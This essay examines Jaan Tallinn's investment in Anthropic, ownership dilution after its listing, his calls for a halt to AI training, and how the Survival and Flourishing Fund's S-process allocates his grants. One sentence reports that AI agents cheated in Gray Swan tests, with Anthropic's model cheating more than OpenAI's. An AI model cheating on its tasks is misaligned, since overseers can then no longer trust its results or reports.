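Some researchers also cannot be persuaded. In the Manifold interview, Tallinn guessed that 10% to 15% of the people at the core of some big labs would welcome AI as humanity's successor. A fairly well-known researcher had told him not to worry because humans are a disposable species.

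### Anthropic as the test case

Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic with colleagues who, according to Semafor's sources, thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn then led Anthropic's first major funding round, worth $124 million. The company announced it in May 2021, a month after the podcast came out. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also funds AI safety work, invested in the same round.

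Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the departure. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached several people, including Tallinn. Both accounts could be true. The second fits Tallinn's argument better, since a founder who is already seeking investors is more likely to find the money elsewhere.

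Tallinn told Semafor that he had liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up the others. He did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who he felt would represent his worries well.

The worry about proliferation conflicts with the premise that the money would have come anyway. If Anthropic would have raised the same sum without him, his investment added nothing to the race between developers. If his investment did add a competitor, it did more than displace other money. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let *d* be the fraction of his money that replaced someone else's, *B* the benefit of each dollar that moves to a friendlier owner, and *H* the harm of each extra dollar that speeds up the race. The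 investment does more good than harm when

$$dB > (1-d)H, \quad \text{that is, when } d > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If an extra dollar does four times as much harm as a friendlier owner does good, at least 80% of the money must displace other investors' money to avoid net harm. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. But *d* was probably lower in 2021, when Anthropic had no product and a lead investor could help bring in others, than when the company went public in November 2026. Demand for shares then exceeded supply, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), so other buyers would immediately have replaced anyone who stayed away. But by then a friendly shareholder could do very little, so *B* was close to zero. An early investor has more influence but is also more likely to add to the race.

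Tallinn later counted Anthropic, which he had helped fund, among the rivals that spoiled Hassabis's plan, so the worry about proliferation seems justified.

In his favour, the founders he chose have stayed worried. Tallinn said Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. He also told Hsu that Amodei and Hassabis had called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. This is good evidence that he picked the right kind of founder, but weaker evidence that the shareholders made a difference, since Hassabis was still calling for a slowdown twelve years after the friendly shareholders had gone.

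Tallinn also gave Hsu a reason to doubt that shareholders are the main constraint. He said that until recently AI companies had not had much free will, because they had to release the best model as quickly as possible to keep revenue and investment coming in. A shareholder who is happy to forgo profit does not remove that pressure, because the company still needs new money from people who want a profit.

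### A shrinking share of a growing company

Each time a company sells new shares, the existing holders own a smaller part of it. If every round cuts a stake by a fraction *c*, a holder who starts with a share $s_0$ has, after *n* rounds,

$$s_n = s_0(1-c)^n.$$

If each of five funding rounds cuts a 10% stake by a fifth, the stake falls to 8%, 6.4%, 5.1%, 4.1% and finally about 3.3%. The holder can still get very rich. If the company is worth a hundred times as much by then, the stake is worth about 33 times as much, even though it carries only about a third of its original influence.

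An investor can prevent this only by buying the same percentage of every new issue as they already own of the company, which soon becomes impossible for most individuals. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its listing, according to "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026). Keeping a 1% stake through a sale of new shares that large would cost about $810 million.

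Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is now close to 1%. Деловые ведомости, an Estonian business paper, put his total wealth at €15.5 billion (roughly $17.6 billion) at the listing price, and the compilers of Äripäev's Estonian rich list said that Anthropic makes up most of it. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price, so even if Tallinn owned nothing else, he would hold only about 1.2% of it.

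Google and Amazon have much larger stakes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14%, under a contractual limit of 15%, and that estimates put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens. The seven co-founders had about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 1.3% of the company each, so Tallinn probably owns a little less than any one of them.

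An investor's share of a company's stock can differ from its share of the votes. In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would gain the power to elect a growing number of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Such a trust can protect a cautious founder more reliably than a friendly investor can, because issuing new shares doesn't dilute its power. Ciobanu (2026) reported in *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* that Yasmin Razavi was the only outside investor on the board after the listing. Razavi is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, the kind of investor Tallinn had hoped to displace.

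Tallinn told Hsu that as Anthropic has grown, each stakeholder has "less and less voice", and that things now move too fast for anyone who is not in town to follow. He had no direct part in the decision to delay the Mythos model.

Later shareholders have less reason to be patient. Anthropic will enter the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December 2026, and funds that track the index will then buy its shares whatever the company does. Employees own shares too. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026). One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. The question suggests that Anthropic's leaders think employees could also press for profit.

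### From friendly shareholder to calling for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most advanced systems for six months. Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address the problem. He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but was not sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such models.

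The missing signatures are a harsh test of his influence, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and a friendly shareholder can't change that. Tallinn told Hsu three years later that the institute had chosen six months partly to make it obvious that any pause would require government intervention. If so, the companies' refusal should not have surprised him much, although he may also have made the story neater in hindsight.

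By the time of the Semafor interview, Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computation a company may use to train a new model. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In October 2023, the US government began asking companies to report training runs that reached that level. A cap set there would have let most of those Claude models through, so it would have to be lower.

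Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in December 2026, saying he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI is not kept under human control. He said AI is now helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop", though people could keep using existing models in the meantime. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reported that he thought governments were becoming more aware of the risks but had done little about them. He saw one step in the right direction, the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic to make it easier for the company to restrain itself.

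A complete halt to training is simpler than a cap in that companies could not get around it by switching to another kind of training, though someone would still have to detect training done in secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that same week against limiting models by how well they predict text before the later stages of training. He wrote that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

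### Profiting from what he warns about

The Wall Street Journal profiled Tallinn in September 2026 as a man earning billions from a technology he fears, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026). The BBC mentioned two common suspicions about the industry's warnings. Some critics consider the warnings product hype, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and others think the biggest developers want rules that would protect their lead.

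Hype is a poor explanation for Tallinn's views, because he held them before he had anything to sell. A four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, convinced him in March 2009, before DeepMind existed. By 2011 he put the chance of extinction through an AI catastrophe in double digits. The halt he now proposes would also hurt him financially. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but investors who value it at well over a trillion dollars presumably expect better ones.

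The suspicion about protecting a lead is harder to dismiss. Expensive licensing rules would mainly keep out newcomers, whereas a halt would bind Anthropic too. But a halt would also stop rivals from training better models, so the leading companies would stay ahead while it lasted. An investor in one of them would lose less from a halt than an investor in a company trying to catch up.

Tallinn's financial interest matters more when he praises Anthropic than when he warns about AI. The claim that Anthropic is the most careful lab helps a company he partly owns, so it needs support from people with no stake in it, and that support is mixed. OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's in the Gray Swan tests of how often agents cheat.

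Another defence of the investments, which Tallinn did not give in 2021, is that the profits can pay for safety work. He told Hsu that the world probably spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. At that rate, his fortune could cover all of the safety spending for more than seventeen years. To spend it, he has to sell shares, mostly to the ordinary investors he once meant to displace. He owns about 1% of the company and has little voice in it, so he would lose hardly any influence by selling, and the shares would probably help his cause more by funding grants. If he is right that the danger is only a few years away, he has little time to make those grants.

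## The software process that allocates Tallinn's grants

Tallinn's strategy combines investments and grants. He makes many of the grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes applications from charities and companies and recommends how much he should give to each. The fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Tallinn compared it to a small three-layer neural network, with applicants at the bottom, evaluators called recommenders in the middle, and funders at the top.

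### How the money moves

Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. Three numbers define the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those two points. Recommenders can also rate an imaginary applicant called "hold", which returns money to the funders for a later round.

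The recommenders then debate their ratings on record and can revise them or continue to disagree. The funders read the debates and draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves. The software then hands out a simulated budget in steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 goes through the recommender the funder values most at that point, to the applicant that recommender values most.

In an invented example with steps of $100,000, there is one funder, two recommenders (A and B) and two applicants (X and Y).

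| Rating | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's value for A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Funder's value for B | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A's value for X | 10 | 4 | |
| A's value for Y | 6 | 5 | |
| B's value for X | 3 | 2 | |
| B's value for Y | 8 | 7 | |

The funder values A's first step at 10 and B's at 8, so the first step goes through A, who gives it to X. The funder now values A's next step at 6 and B's first at 8, so the second step goes through B to Y. The third goes through A again, because the funder values A's next step at 6 and B's at 5. X and Y have each received one step, and A values the next one at 4 for X and 5 for Y, so A chooses Y. X ends up with $100,000 and Y with $200,000.

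If the budget had been only $100,000, X would have received all of it. A committee that averaged the ratings would have chosen Y, whose first step averages 7, compared with 6.5 for X. The fund intends this difference because it wants to support projects that excite at least one recommender, even if the others are lukewarm.

The curves also reward applicants for asking for a lot. In 2021 the software assumed by default that value falls in a straight line. If the first dollar is worth $v_0$ and money stops being useful at $M$, the next dollar after a grant of $x$ is worth

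$$v(x) = v_0\left(1 - \frac{x}{M}\right).$$

If the first dollar is worth 10 and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, the applicant receives half of $M$. A charity that can use $200,000 therefore gets $100,000, but if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets the $200,000 it can use. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but then they are choosing numbers to produce a grant they already have in mind. The fund planned to let them enter any declining curve instead.

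### Do recommenders have to be honest?

Tallinn said recommenders "just have to be honest" because they don't know how much money will flow through them, so their ratings have to make sense at any budget. The design does prevent one common trick, in which a member of a committee that averages scores gains influence by giving more extreme ones. If a recommender multiplied every rating by ten, nothing would change, because the software only compares that recommender's ratings with each other.

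But A can still gain by underrating an applicant that B would fund anyway. Suppose each directs one step of $100,000, and A goes first. Three applicants, P, Q and R, can use one step each. A values P at 10, Q at 9 and R at 0. B values P at 8, R at 3 and Q at 0. If A is honest, A funds P and B funds R, which is worth 10 to A. If A pretends P is worth only 8, A funds Q and B funds P, which is worth 19 to A.

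Not knowing the budget makes this a gamble. If B turns out to have no money, P gets nothing and A ends up with only the 9 from Q. Let *q* be the chance that B funds P. Underrating P pays when

$$9 + 10q > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.1.$$

So A needs only a slightly better than one in ten chance that B will pay. Real recommenders could often be surer than that. In the second round of 2021, the recommender with the most money to direct had only about twice as much as the one with the least, so each could expect the others to have some. They also learned from the debates which applicants the others liked, and they could see roughly where the money was going before they had to lock their ratings.

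The recommenders in that round appear to have mostly resisted the temptation to game the ratings. Funders can give less money to a recommender who does so, and can decline to invite that person again. This deters crude manipulation, but an 8 given in place of a sincere 10 looks just like an honest opinion. Tallinn's claim is therefore too strong. Uncertainty about the budget makes gaming riskier, but honesty still depends a good deal on his choice of recommenders.

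A later change slightly weakens the incentive to underrate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. If A underrates P, P's average falls too. But the synthetic mean directed only about a tenth of the money in 2025, so the incentive remains.

### The power of one enthusiast

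Funding projects that only one person loves helps unusual ideas, which committees often reject, but it also lowers the bar for funding. In the second 2021 round, every recommender would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found something to fund that the others had passed over.

The method also handles harmful projects badly. Recommenders can rate a project at zero whether they think it is dangerous or just useless, and a zero doesn't stop someone else from funding it. In 2021 recommenders could keep a grant they opposed off the public list, though the applicant still got the money. They unanimously gave up that power, partly because not using it would have looked like approval. The fund now marks disputed grants with asterisks. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly opposed a recommendation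 of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, which stayed on the list.

A few recommenders can determine most of an organisation's grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Three recommenders in a group called the Freedom Track supplied $1.56 million of this, and the six in the Main Track supplied $46,000. Two of those six, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. Under the rules of the 2021 round, recommenders could not fund an organisation if they had a conflict of interest, so a different Main Track panel would probably have given MIRI more.

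A year earlier MIRI had received $54,000, all of it from the Freedom Track. At least two of that track's three recommenders served in both years, so a change of recommenders can't fully explain the thirtyfold increase. MIRI may have needed the money more in 2025, or made a better case for it.

### Where the money has gone

The table adds up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from the fund's pages for those years.

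| Year | Total, $ million | Fund's estimate beforehand, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | 2.0 | 1–2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 3.3–4.5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 17–22 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 13–18 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 19–31 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 6–19 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 10–20 |
| 2026 | | 20–40 |

That makes about $146 million up to the end of 2025. Some of it did not come from Tallinn. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was another funder in the first 2021 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). The 2023 total includes $9.6 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for Tallinn. The large overshoots support part of Tallinn's argument about honesty, since even a recommender who had read the published estimate would have had a poor idea of the 2025 budget.

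The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. The total in the table is slightly higher because some applicants had already received more in quick advance payments, called Speculation Grants, than the recommenders later proposed, and they could keep the difference. Applicants also need a Speculation Grant to be sure of an evaluation, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

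About $9.7 million of the 2025 money depends on applicants raising funds elsewhere. Under these matching pledges, introduced that year, Tallinn adds between 25 cents and $4 to each outside dollar, up to a limit. MIRI had to raise an equal amount to claim its full $1.39 million pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it needed about $2.8 million to claim $696,000. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a ratings boost because the software counted the effect of the outside money. This boost is too large if the other donors would have given anyway.

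The largest recommendation in 2025, $2.04 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. The AI Policy Institute came next with $1.64 million, followed by MIRI and then SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, with $1.5 million. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its political arm led with a combined $2.77 million. The fund ran a separate $4.1 million round that year for hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips or prove that they comply. Such hardware could help rivals check whether the others are keeping to a pause.

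*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by the work described on their websites and estimated that AI received about $29 million, or 86% of the funding, and biosecurity about 7%. AI's share fits Tallinn's view that AI is the greatest existential risk, but the analysis suggests that earlier rounds were more varied. Some older grantees had moved into AI.

In its 2026 plans, the Survival and Flourishing Fund broadened its range again, setting aside $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with separate recommenders. Together these come to 30% of the planned total. The fund included animal welfare partly because it thinks the way people treat other species may influence how AI systems treat sentient life. It scheduled the main results for September 2026 and the rest for the end of November.

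Even $40 million would be about 0.2% of Tallinn's fortune, with his Anthropic shares valued at the listing price. The fund made its estimate before the listing, when his shares were harder to sell, so his giving in 2027 will be better evidence of how quickly he means to give the money away.

### Paying for software that nobody would sell

Tallinn told Perry that investing is in some ways easier than giving, because customers and revenue show how a company is doing, and a charity often has neither. He had therefore become keen on paying non-profits to write software that companies have no incentive to make. A funder can measure how much people use a program and, if the market would never have produced it, has a clear idea of what would have happened without the grant. With a research institute, it is much harder to know what its staff would have discovered, or where they would have worked,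 without his money.

The argument is good but incomplete, because a gap in the market doesn't prove that nobody would have filled it. Another donor might have paid for the same program, or volunteers might have written it. Companies may also have ignored it because few people want it. Use is also only a rough guide to value. SecureDNA's main purpose is to stop somebody from building a dangerous pathogen, and prevented attacks are much harder to count than screened orders.

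Perry objected that some "squishy" things that are hard to measure seem really important. Tallinn agreed and said he would fund both, and much of his grant money still goes to research and policy groups. He valued software mainly because it would give him faster feedback on his own giving. But learning to pick useful programs may not make him much better at picking alignment researchers.

The S-process is software of this kind, and it has not done well on the measure Tallinn proposed, adoption by other people. The second 2021 round had three funders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). The 2024 and 2025 rounds had only Tallinn, and both announcements described the app as "still being developed for broader use".

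Because the curves extend beyond the actual budget, the fund could calculate who would benefit if another donor appeared, which an ordinary committee would struggle to do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives results for an extra $5 million and $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would get $780,000 of the $5 million or $950,000 of the $15 million. METR, which tests AI models, would get $220,000 or $1.21 million. SecureBio is therefore the higher priority for a donor with a few million dollars, but METR becomes more attractive to someone with much more to give.

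The fund's announcements list recipients and amounts, but they don't show whether the process leads to better grants, because they don't compare what the grantees achieved with what a committee's choices would have achieved. The software can combine recommenders' judgements consistently, but it can't make up for missing research. In the second 2021 round, recommenders were short of time, usually only one of them investigated an organisation in any depth, and some six- and seven-figure grants rested on little research.

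In a fair trial, an S-process panel and an ordinary committee would review the same applications, and a few years later outsiders would judge the results without knowing which group had chosen which grant. An easier first step would be to have two S-process panels work separately and see how far they agree. Comparing the existing tracks wouldn't show this, because once one track has funded an applicant, another dollar to that applicant is worth less to the other tracks, so their grants would differ even if their opinions were identical.
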